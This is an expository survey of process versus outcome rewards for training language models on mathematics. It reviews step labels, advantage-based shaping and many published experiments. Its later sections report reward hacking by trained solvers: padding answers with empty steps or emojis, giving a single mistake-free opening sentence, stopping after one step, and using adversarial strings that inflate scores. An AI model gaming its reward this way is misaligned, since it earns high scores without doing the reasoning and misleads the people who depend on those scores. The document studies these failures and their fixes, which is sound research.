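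Outcome and process feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers but quite different rates of bad reasoning. In one problem about face masks, a solver trained on its own right answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total of 12. The reasoning figures are noisy. The 19.8% reasoning error rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% if one annotator were enough.

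The outcome reward model was trained on outcome labels, but its predictions agreed with them only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the human step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. This would explain why training the solver against the outcome reward model, instead of directly on right answers, cut its rate of flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

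*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) reports a larger comparison, using models based on GPT-4 and harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Labellers supplied about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The process reward model learned to predict these labels, and the product of its step scores estimated the probability that a whole solution was free of mistakes. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, it selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems.

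On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of human labellers. The models trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues saw little difference because they had few step labels and many outcome labels.

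Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose answers and never trained the solver on them, so their experiment can't show whether a solver would learn to exploit the scores.

The labels also measured progress as well as correctness. A step counted as positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, and as neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify but made no progress. In an early phase of labelling, solutions grew one step at a time from steps that labellers had approved, and many got stuck in runs of neutral steps. When the scores were used to choose among finished solutions, accuracy was similar whether neutral steps counted as good (78.2%) or bad (77.4%). The choice would presumably matter more if a solver could earn a reward for each neutral step.

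### The chance of success, from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an automatic procedure. A second model, the completer, writes several continuations from each step of a solution, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. The soft label for a step is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

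The soft label estimates the chance of success directly, while the hard label depends heavily on the number of continuations. Suppose a step is wrong but the completer recovers from it 20% of the time. Under hard labelling, the step is labelled good with probability $1-0.8^4$, or 59%, with 4 continuations, and 83% with 8. Wang, Li and colleagues observed the same tendency when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels matched theirs for 86% of steps with 4 continuations, and for fewer steps when there were more continuations. Still, reward models trained on hard and soft labels chose answers about equally well, and the main experiments used hard labels.

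Math-Shepherd, unlike the work of Lightman and colleagues, also used its step scores to train solvers, giving a reward at the end of every step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring the steps added about two points on each benchmark.

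The automatic labels even worked better than Lightman and colleagues' human labels for choosing among solutions to MATH problems. The comparison is not quite fair to the human labels, because there were only a quarter as many and they described solutions by GPT-4, whereas the solutions being judged came from weaker open models.

A step's chance of success depends on both the step and the completer that continues from it. A stronger completer recovers from more mistakes, so the same wrong step gets a higher score even though its correctness hasn't changed.

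### Why chances of success should not be added up

Suppose each step's reward is the chance of reaching the right answer after that step, and training maximises the sum. In one solution, three steps raise that chance from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, when the answer turns out to be right. The rewards add up to 2.6. If the model restates the question ten times while the chance is 0.9, each restatement adds 0.9 and the total becomes 11.6. If it then gets the last step wrong, the total is still 10.6, about four times what the short, correct solution earns.

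The same restatements add nothing to a sum of advantages, because they don't change the chance of reaching the correct answer. With or without them, the correct solution scores $0.2+0.2+0.1=0.5$ and the wrong one scores $0.2+0.2-0.9=-0.5$.

Averaging the chances doesn't solve the problem. The short solution averages 0.87, and the padded correct solution averages 0.89. With 100 restatements instead of ten, even a solution that ends with a wrong answer averages 0.89.

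Methods for choosing among finished solutions often don't add up the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which slightly favours short solutions, and Wang, Li and colleagues took the lowest one. Both rules suit a proof, which one bad step can ruin. For agents that use tools, taking the highest step score may work better. It worked best by far when a process reward model ranked attempts at tool-use tasks in *ToolComp* (2025), possibly because an agent can recover from a failed tool call.

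Summing chances of success has another problem besides padding. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives an example in which every episode has exactly two steps. The agent first chooses between situations B and C. Its second action can earn 1 or 0 in B, and 2/3 or 1/2 in C. The best plan is to go to B and earn 1. But the scores come from a policy $\mu$ that goes to B and would choose the worse second action in either situation. It would earn 0 in B and 1/2 in C, so those are the Q-values of the two first choices.

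| Route, with the better second action | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to C and loses a third of the achievable reward. The Q-value of going to C includes the reward that the policy $\mu$ would earn there, and the next step's Q-value counts that reward again. Advantages avoid this double counting by subtracting the value already counted at the previous step.

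### Progress is a shaped outcome reward

When a model writes text, the next state is the old text plus the new step, so transitions are deterministic. Let $r$ be the outcome reward, which is zero until the last step, and let $V^\mu$ be zero once the solution has ended. Then $Q^\mu(s,a)=r+V^\mu(s')$, and therefore

$$A^\mu(s,a)=r+\big[V^\mu(s')-V^\mu(s)\big].$$

The bracketed term is an undiscounted potential-based shaping reward with $V^\mu$ as the potential. Over a whole solution, the advantages add up to the outcome reward minus the initial chance of success, which the model can't influence.

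Jia and colleagues prove a corresponding result that also covers random transitions. If $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ is the expected sum of $\mu$'s advantages when policy $\pi$ acts, then

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the advantages of any policy, even a hopeless one, rank all policies exactly as the outcome reward does.

This guarantee holds for exact advantages. Adding the differences between successive estimates of $V^\mu$ to the true outcome is ordinary potential-based shaping, so it keeps the guarantee even if the estimates are wrong. A network that predicts advantages directly lacks this protection, because its errors may not cancel. Jia and colleagues' bound on the resulting loss grows with the number of steps and with how often a policy can reach situations that were rare in the network's training data.

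### Whose progress helps a model learn

A score that doesn't change the ranking of policies may also fail to speed up learning. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that rewarding a model with its own advantages only makes the update larger, because standard policy-gradient methods already use those advantages. They therefore measure progress with a different policy, which they call the prover.

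A prover that is too strong is useless, since it solves the problem whether or not the last step helped. For example, say a good step raises the model's own chance of solving the problem from 0.1 to 0.3, and the prover is the same model given $K$ attempts. The prover succeeds if any attempt does, so its chance is $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the model's chance on one attempt. With $K=4$, the step raises the prover's chance from 0.34 to 0.76, so the progress score is 0.42, about twice the 0.2 rise in the model's own chance. With $K=50$, the prover almost always succeeds even without the step, and the score is about 0.005. Setlur and colleagues found that values of $K$ above 1 but not too large worked best. Some provers weaker than the model also helped, as long as they succeeded more often after the model's good steps than after its bad ones.

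"Rewarding Progress" tested scores for how much each step changes the chance of a correct final answer, using Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Compared with outcome reward models, these progress scores made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Earlier automatic step scores had gained only 1% to 2%. Progress scores also helped in searches that keep only a few partial solutions. Ranking partial solutions by their chance of success can keep a step that lowers a promising solution's chance by 0.05 and discard one that raises a weaker solution's chance by 0.20.

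However, the training method departs from potential-based shaping in one respect. If each step got credit for all later progress as well as its own, the prover's scores would telescope and, on average, leave the direction of the update unchanged. Setlur and colleagues instead credit a step with only its own progress. Its effective reward is

$$Q^\pi(s,a)+\alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\alpha$ is a weight. This can change what the model learns, for better or worse. Suppose step X leaves the model with a 20% chance of success but raises the prover's chance by 0.3, while step Y leaves the model with a 40% chance and the prover's unchanged. For any $\alpha$ above 2/3, the update favours X. Setlur and colleagues accordingly want a prover whose judgements of progress correlate with the model's own, and the result of Jia and colleagues doesn't vouch for this method.

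"Rewarding Progress" argues that progress is a better target than correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer. That is reasonable if the objective is only the final answer. If the objective includes an explanation that a student can follow, a progress score can favour steps that make the explanation worse.

### When maximising step rewards still gives the best outcomes

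Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state a general condition. At every point $h$ in an episode, let $\mathcal A^*_{S}(h)$ be the set of actions that are best for the total step reward from there on, and $\mathcal A^*_{\text{out}}(h)$ the set that are best for the final outcome. Every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if

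$$\mathcal A^*_{S}(h)\subseteq\mathcal A^*_{\text{out}}(h)\quad\text{for every }h.$$

The step rewards may therefore rule out some of the best actions, but they must never rank a worse action first, even in a tie. Small errors are harmless if the gap between the best action and the next best is large enough. If the best action has a 0.8 chance of success and the next best 0.7, the best action still ranks first as long as the step rewards misstate each of these values by less than 0.05.

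The condition nearly restates what it means to preserve the best outcomes, and checking it requires knowing the optimal actions. But it rightly tests cumulative rewards instead of individual scores. Wu and colleagues checked it in a task small enough to solve exactly, where an agent has to guess a hidden target and can first pay for tools that return noisy clues. An optimal planner considers how each clue will affect later choices. Agents trained on the final outcome behaved most like this planner, while those rewarded only for the immediate gain from each clue behaved like a short-sighted rule that values each clue as if it were the last. A dense reward built from potentials restored the planner's behaviour.

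They then varied how much credit an action gets for later gains, from none (0) to full credit (1). In test situations where the planner and the short-sighted rule disagree, the step reward stopped favouring any wrong action between 0.90 and 0.95. The agents also switched from the short-sighted rule to the planner as credit increased, but they did so between 0.5 and 0.7, and their behaviour barely changed after 0.95. A pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, given the task in ordinary English, showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step rewards. The tasks are small and use hand-written scores, but the results suggest that crediting a step only with its own progress, as Setlur and colleagues do, is risky when the outcome reward doesn't outweigh it.

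### What step labels add to outcome labels

Step labels might still be worth their price if a learner needed far fewer of them. Jia and colleagues' main theorem limits how large that advantage can be. Take $n$ episodes of $H$ steps each, collected by some policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, and record only each episode's total reward. Then fit a reward for individual steps whose sums match these totals as closely as possible. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated return is, up to a constant, at most

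$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $C$ is the coverage, meaning the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ take any particular action in any particular state. In the worst case, learning from true step rewards also requires data in proportion to $C$, so learning from outcome labels requires more data by at most a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. The bound allows for $H^3$ times as many episodes, which is 1,000 times as many for ten steps.

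Totals are enough, even though errors on different steps can cancel, because episodes share states. A fitted reward might be 0.5 too high on one step and 0.5 too low on the next, and a new policy could exploit this if it could take the first step without the second. But suppose two openings lead to the same middle state, from which there are two endings. If the totals are right for all four combinations, both openings must have the same error and both endings the opposite one. Every route through that state then has the right total, so no policy can exploit the errors.

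Text has no such shared states, because the state includes everything written so far, so two texts that open differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the level of tokens, covering all states and actions amounts to covering whole texts. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 particular steps, it is about a million times as likely to write the complete text. The theorem remains true, but its guarantee is then too weak to show that outcome labels are enough in practice.

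The theorem also assumes that the total includes everything the designer cares about. An outcome label gives full marks to the solution with two days in a day, and no number of outcome labels can show that an annotator would object to it. Step labels can therefore add information whenever sound reasoning is part of the objective.

Step labels from a reference solution can also help a weak solver find right answers. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using GRPO. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for running too long. The validity column gives the share of 45 solutions whose reasoning was well formed.

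| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

Process rewards raised accuracy by ten points, but the reasoning became longer and, contrary to the abstract, less often valid. Matching individual calculations evidently doesn't ensure that they form a coherent argument. The validity figures are rough because they come from only 45 solutions and one small model. The gain in accuracy also doesn't come from locating mistakes, since the process reward is a single number for the whole answer and gives partial credit without identifying which steps earned it. Singh and colleagues' dense reward, which did locate progress within a solution, did worse than outcome rewards at an equal token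 budget.

### Step scores from outcome labels alone

A scorer can also learn to judge steps without being trained on step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) describe TIPS, a method in which a language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. The model receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Its step labels don't affect the reward, but GRPO reinforces the whole response, so careful checking becomes more likely if it leads to better verdicts.

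Fan and colleagues derive a condition for this to work. Let $Z$ be the written thoughts, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the model represents before it starts thinking. If its verdicts are wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information that the thoughts contain about the steps. The right side is the uncertainty about the outcome before thinking, minus the uncertainty due to wrong verdicts and the uncertainty that would remain even if every step label were known. Suppose the outcome is initially a coin toss (1 bit), 10% of verdicts are wrong (0.47 bits), and knowing every step label would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.43 bits about which steps are valid. The bound doesn't guarantee that the model records this information correctly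 in its step labels.

On ProcessBench, where a scorer has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none, Fan and colleagues compared several ways of training the same model with 4 billion parameters. The scores are F1 scores, averaged over four sets of problems:

| Training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 63.8 |
| Step labels from sampled continuations (SCAN) | 61.7 |
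| 3,200 outcome labels (ImplicitPRM) | 26.7 |
| 3,200 outcome labels (AutoPSV) | 28.6 |
| 197,000 outcome labels (AutoPSV) | 45.3 |
| 3,200 outcome labels (TIPS) | 77.7 |

A version of the model that already reasoned at length reached 85.2 with TIPS. The older outcome-only methods, ImplicitPRM and AutoPSV, derive step scores without written reasoning and did worse than prompting the untrained model. TIPS probably improves the model's existing ability to check mathematics, since 3,200 yes-or-no labels contain very little information about what makes a step valid.

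On tasks for tool-using agents, TIPS raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. The inequality gives one reason to expect a smaller gain on these tasks. An agent may succeed despite a bad step or fail despite good ones, so the outcome is weaker evidence about the steps.

### A teacher that scores every token

The finest possible feedback comes from a teacher model that scores each token the learner writes. A natural score is how much more likely the teacher was to write that token than the learner:

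$$r_t=\log\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy and $\pi$ the learner's. Over a whole text, these scores add up on average to $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_T)$, the negative of the KL divergence between learner and teacher. This is never above zero, and it equals zero only when the learner writes every text with the same probability as the teacher. The reward therefore specifies the teacher's behaviour and doesn't mention the goal.

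Suppose the teacher answers a question correctly 70% of the time. A learner that copies the teacher exactly scores 0 even though it is wrong 30% of the time, while one that always answers correctly scores $\log 0.7$, or about −0.36. Training would therefore push the second learner towards the teacher's mistakes. If the score leaves out the learner's term and rewards only $\log\pi_T$, the highest-scoring policy writes the teacher's most likely text, whether or not it is right.

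The same teacher could instead supply advantages, which use it only to estimate the chance of success, not to compare the learner with it. The sum of these advantages ranks policies by how often they reach the right answer, so a learner that always succeeds would score higher than one that copies the teacher.

Copying is harmless when the teacher already does what the designer wants. In the clue-buying task, Wu and colleagues also trained a model to imitate choices based on the optimal planner's action values, and that model came closest to the planner. If the teacher makes mistakes, as ordinary teachers do, the designer can add the outcome reward back. When the learner maximises the outcome reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best policy has the same exponential form as before, $\pi_T\,e^{R/\beta}$, with the teacher in place of the original model. The learner in the example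 would be right 86% of the time with $\beta=1$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta=0.2$. But if the teacher assigns zero probability to a right answer, this policy does too, however small $\beta$ is.

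## What happens when a model is trained against learned step scores

A process reward model (PRM), like any learned reward, can be accurate on its training data but wrong about the text a solver writes after training on its scores. In each round of training, the solver writes solutions, the PRM scores their steps, and an update makes high-scoring steps more likely, so the next batch contains a little more of whatever the PRM overrates.

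A PRM can be good at choosing among finished solutions and still be bad at training a solver, because training can make a rare trick common. Suppose one solution in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the top score. If the PRM picks the best of 16 solutions, there is only about a 1.6% chance that any of them contains the trick. But if every update doubles the odds that the solver uses the trick, about half of all solutions contain it after ten updates.

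### Padding with harmless steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2 family on mathematics. A right answer earned 5 points, and every step also earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1. Six trivial steps could therefore earn more than a right answer.

The model soon learned this. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93, and then added steps with no content. This solution earned 146 points. Later in training, some steps were just a single word or an emoji.

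The PRM was not badly wrong about a step like "Solve", because it had learned from *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels, and an empty step doesn't stop a continuation from reaching the right answer. The problem is that every positive score adds to the total, even the 0.12 for a step containing only "ready".

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.93 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.2 gets −0.6, so extra steps can never raise the total.

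The second repair, Delta, takes differences between neighbouring steps. If a solution has $K$ steps with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the new rewards are

$$r'_k=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1,\\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k=K-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K.\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no PRM reward because the outcome reward already covers it. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. The new rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score, because 0.7 and 0.8 are each added once and subtracted once. The rewards from the second step on add up to 0.7, that step's score. Each step before the last is therefore credited with its own score and the final answer, and padding the solution with extra steps adds no reward.

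These are the accuracies on MATH, first when the model always writes its most likely next token and then when it samples:

| Reward | Most likely token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus an outcome reward model | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus step scores (after one epoch) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
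| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, presumably because it only estimates what the answer check already measures exactly. The raw step scores left the model worse than before training. With both repairs, the step scores helped, but only by about a point.

Delta looks like potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. Its rewards add up to the score of the first step, which the model writes, whereas those in potential-based shaping add up to a total the model can't influence. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, examined the effect in about 84,000 solutions, where each step has a label of 1 or −1 and a right answer is worth 1. Under Delta, 13.5% of the solutions were wrong but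 had the highest return for their question.

Forbes and colleagues suggest subtracting a solution's average step score from each of its step scores. The resulting step rewards add up to zero, so the total equals the outcome reward and a wrong answer can't earn more than a right one. They tested this on existing solutions but did not train a model with it. The problem with Delta also depends on how the step and outcome rewards are weighted. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the first step could add at most 1 and a right answer added 5, so a wrong answer could never earn more than a right one.

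DeepSeek's engineers ran into the same difficulties when they developed *DeepSeek-R1*, and they list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. They give three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels are often poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, like other learned rewards, PRMs risk being hacked and take extra resources to retrain. The engineers still thought PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search. Their judgement comes from practice rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits what Gao and colleagues measured.

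### High scores without right answers

Gao and colleagues rewarded their solver partly for correct answers, but in *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used PRM scores as the only reward. They used GRPO and two openly available PRMs to train a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

The first, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success, so the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3% to 4%. The solver had learned to write elaborate but wrong reasoning.

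The second, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest score of any step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The solver now answered every problem with a single sentence that contained no mistake: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the first solver's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, without changing the mathematics, to see how much of its gain was due to wording. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) depended on style. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the rest to content, but content that raises the score isn't necessarily better reasoning, and on the training problems it almost never led to a right answer.

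Rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changes their scores. With a larger version of the Skywork PRM, rephrasing lowered the score by 0.02 on average. A designer who had tested the PRM only on ordinary text would have concluded that style doesn't affect its scores.

Some weaknesses were visible before training, though. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and left only the solution, the average score fell by just 0.07 for the Qwen PRM and 0.20 for the larger Skywork one. The scores therefore can't depend much on whether the solution answers the question.

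They also searched for strings of 100 tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. For the small Skywork PRM, the best string raised the average score on eight unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork PRM's score rose from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen PRM's score fell. Yet the Qwen PRM was the one that training defeated within 100 steps. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, which left the worst step in place, while training could teach the model to drop the solution altogether. So resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence that a PRM will hold up under reinforcement learning.

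The experiment is close to a worst case. The policy was small, and the problems were so hard for it that it had almost no right answers to reinforce. It also had no outcome reward to correct it once higher step scores stopped meaning better answers. The results show that these PRMs can't replace an answer check under such conditions. A stronger solver on easier problems might improve for a while before it finds an exploit, and later experiments in this section suggest that some do.

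### Sums, minimums and last steps

The solvers failed in opposite ways partly because the rewards combined the step scores differently. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that adding the scores is the main cause of reward hacking. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead, as people often do when ranking finished solutions.

Suppose a PRM gives positive scores to good steps and negative ones to bad steps. A solver plans its approach in two steps, makes a mistake in the third and builds on it in the fourth:

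| Step | Score | Credit under a sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the solution | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Elaborates the plan | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Makes a mistake | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Builds on the mistake | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones. Training then encourages the planning and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen with a model that learned to think about the problem and never solve it. When the minimum is used instead, the worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. Training then makes the whole approach less likely, as it would with an outcome reward.

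PURE achieves this by reweighting the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, so the ordinary sum of the reweighted rewards approaches the minimum of the original rewards.

Summing step scores from a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels made training collapse at the very beginning. Using the minimum instead let PRM scores alone match the results of training with rewards for right answers in about 30% of the training steps. The best model, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an added outcome reward on a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

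But taking the minimum step score favors short solutions, because an extra step can never raise the minimum and may lower it. Cheng and colleagues observed models that wrote a single step or none at all, and the empty opening sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment is the same failure. Multiplying scores between 0 and 1 has the same bias. Using only the last step's score removes the direct effect of length, but the Skywork run suggests that a solution with bad middle steps can then score well if its ending is convincing.

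Simple corrections for length can also fail. In tests on artificially padded solutions, Gao and colleagues found that dividing the score by the number of steps, or subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, could still give a solution that repeats its last sentence a higher score than the original.

Cheng and colleagues traced some collapses to the outcome checker rather than the PRM. The checker had accepted long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and a few of these were enough to make a model collapse within five updates.

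### A PRM that solvers exploit later

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two PRMs trained on the same solutions. The one trained without labels or correct answers was more robust than the one trained on human step labels.

The second PRM gets its training signal from an ordinary language model. For each possible position of the first mistake, Gadetsky and colleagues insert a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the mistaken one, then measure the probability the language model assigns to these signs. If it assigns 0.9 and 0.8 to the plus signs after the first two steps and 0.7 to the minus sign after the third, a first mistake at the third step scores $\log(0.9\times0.8\times0.7)$, or about −0.69. They score around 13 solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and train the PRM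 to choose positions with high joint scores.

They then used both PRMs to train three solvers with PURE's minimum rule, three times each:

| Solver | PRM from human labels | PRM without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse within 50 updates | No hacking in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred updates | No hacking in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapse around update 30 | Hacking from about update 100 |

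The solvers also failed differently under the two PRMs. With the human-label PRM, they ended up writing empty or nearly empty answers, which still scored about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct step and stopped. When asked for the sum of the values of $n$ with $|2n-7|=3$, it explained that there are two cases and wrote down both equations without solving them, and the PRM scored this answer 0.99.

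To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM in the conventional way on labels from the unsupervised one. The empty answers disappeared, so the difference seems to come from the labels and not the training method. Qwen2.5-7B still exploited the PRM by writing its entire solution as a single step. This is fairly harmless, but it means the PRM scores only whole answers and loses the detail that step scores were meant to provide.

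Averaged over three benchmarks, training on the unsupervised PRM alone beat training on correct answers by 4.1 points for the small mathematics model, 1.7 for the large one and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen2.5-7B figure comes from checkpoints saved before the hacking began, so it assumes that someone notices the hacking in time. The unsupervised PRM is also not especially accurate, with F1 scores of about 40 to 58 for locating the first mistake on the four parts of ProcessBench. A PRM's accuracy on a fixed test evidently doesn't determine how long it can serve as a reward before the model hacks it.

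These runs also weaken one of Cheng and colleagues' conclusions. Gadetsky and colleagues added an outcome reward on 10% of the problems, as PURE recommends, but it did not reliably delay hacking. With the human-label PRM, the 1.5-billion-parameter solver collapsed earlier with the outcome reward than without it. This may be because an empty answer still earned a reward of 0.65 on the other 90% of the problems.

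### Step scores that add up to a prediction of the outcome

The step scores in PURE have no fixed relation to the final answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build that relation into the PRM. Their model predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the one that goes wrong, given that everything before it was fine. The predicted probability that a solution with $T$ steps is right is then

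$$S_T=(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T),$$

and the reward for step $t$ is $\log(1-h_t)$. The rewards add up to $\log S_T$. If three steps carry risks of 10%, 20% and 5%, the solution has a predicted chance of $0.9\times0.8\times0.95$, or 68%, and a total reward of about −0.38. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding doesn't pay.

Zhang and colleagues derive this from potential-based shaping, with $\log S_t$ as the potential, and cite the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode, and the final potential is what remains. Without an outcome reward, the solver maximises the PRM's prediction of success, which is a sensible proxy but still a learned one. The formula also doesn't rule out an empty opening sentence, because such a sentence carries almost no risk of error.

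In practice the method held up well. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. These are the averages of their figures:

| Reward | Without an outcome check | With an outcome check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check alone | | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | not tested |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional step rewards | 48.5% | 49.7% |

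With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose while accuracy fell and the answers grew repetitive. This did not happen with the conditional rewards. Some of their lead is noise, because two of the benchmarks are single years of the AIME, with 30 problems each. On the three largest benchmarks, the conditional rewards alone beat the outcome check by 1.4 points, and the two combined beat it by 4.2.

The method still depends on step labels marking the first mistake in each wrong solution. When Zhang and colleagues withheld these labels, the PRM chose a correct solution from 128 on 38.2% of problems. This rose to 47.6% with a tenth of the labels and 56.6% with all of them.

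### Letting the outcome check decide first

A more cautious approach uses the PRM only where it can't override the outcome check. For instance, step scores could count only when the final answer is right, so an empty answer would earn no reward. But if the scores were summed, the solver could still raise its reward by padding correct answers with extra steps, and it would still learn as little as before from problems where every attempt fails.

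*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does the reverse, using step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails and ordinary GRPO otherwise. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt fails, which happens often. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all of eight attempts 66% of the time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, every attempt failed on 46% of the problems in MATH before training and still failed on 40% after one pass through the data.

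When all attempts fail, the method scores each step by summing its own and all later PRM scores, subtracting the average of these sums over every step of every attempt, and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the sums. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a solver gains nothing from a trick that shifts or stretches all the sums equally, but this doesn't cover a trick that appears in only some attempts. Suppose one failed solution has two steps, another has four, and every step scores 0.9. The average sum is 1.95. The first two steps of the longer solution have sums of 3.6 and 2.7 and become more likely, while both steps of the shorter one become less likely. The method therefore still rewards padding, though the gate limits the damage.

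In the experiments, the gate apparently mattered more than the exact way of turning step scores into a reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8% over six benchmarks and *VeriGate* averaged 27.8%, but *VeriGate* without the gate fell to 21.7%. Rewarding the product of the step scores gave only 10.0%, and adding the gate raised this to 26.7%.

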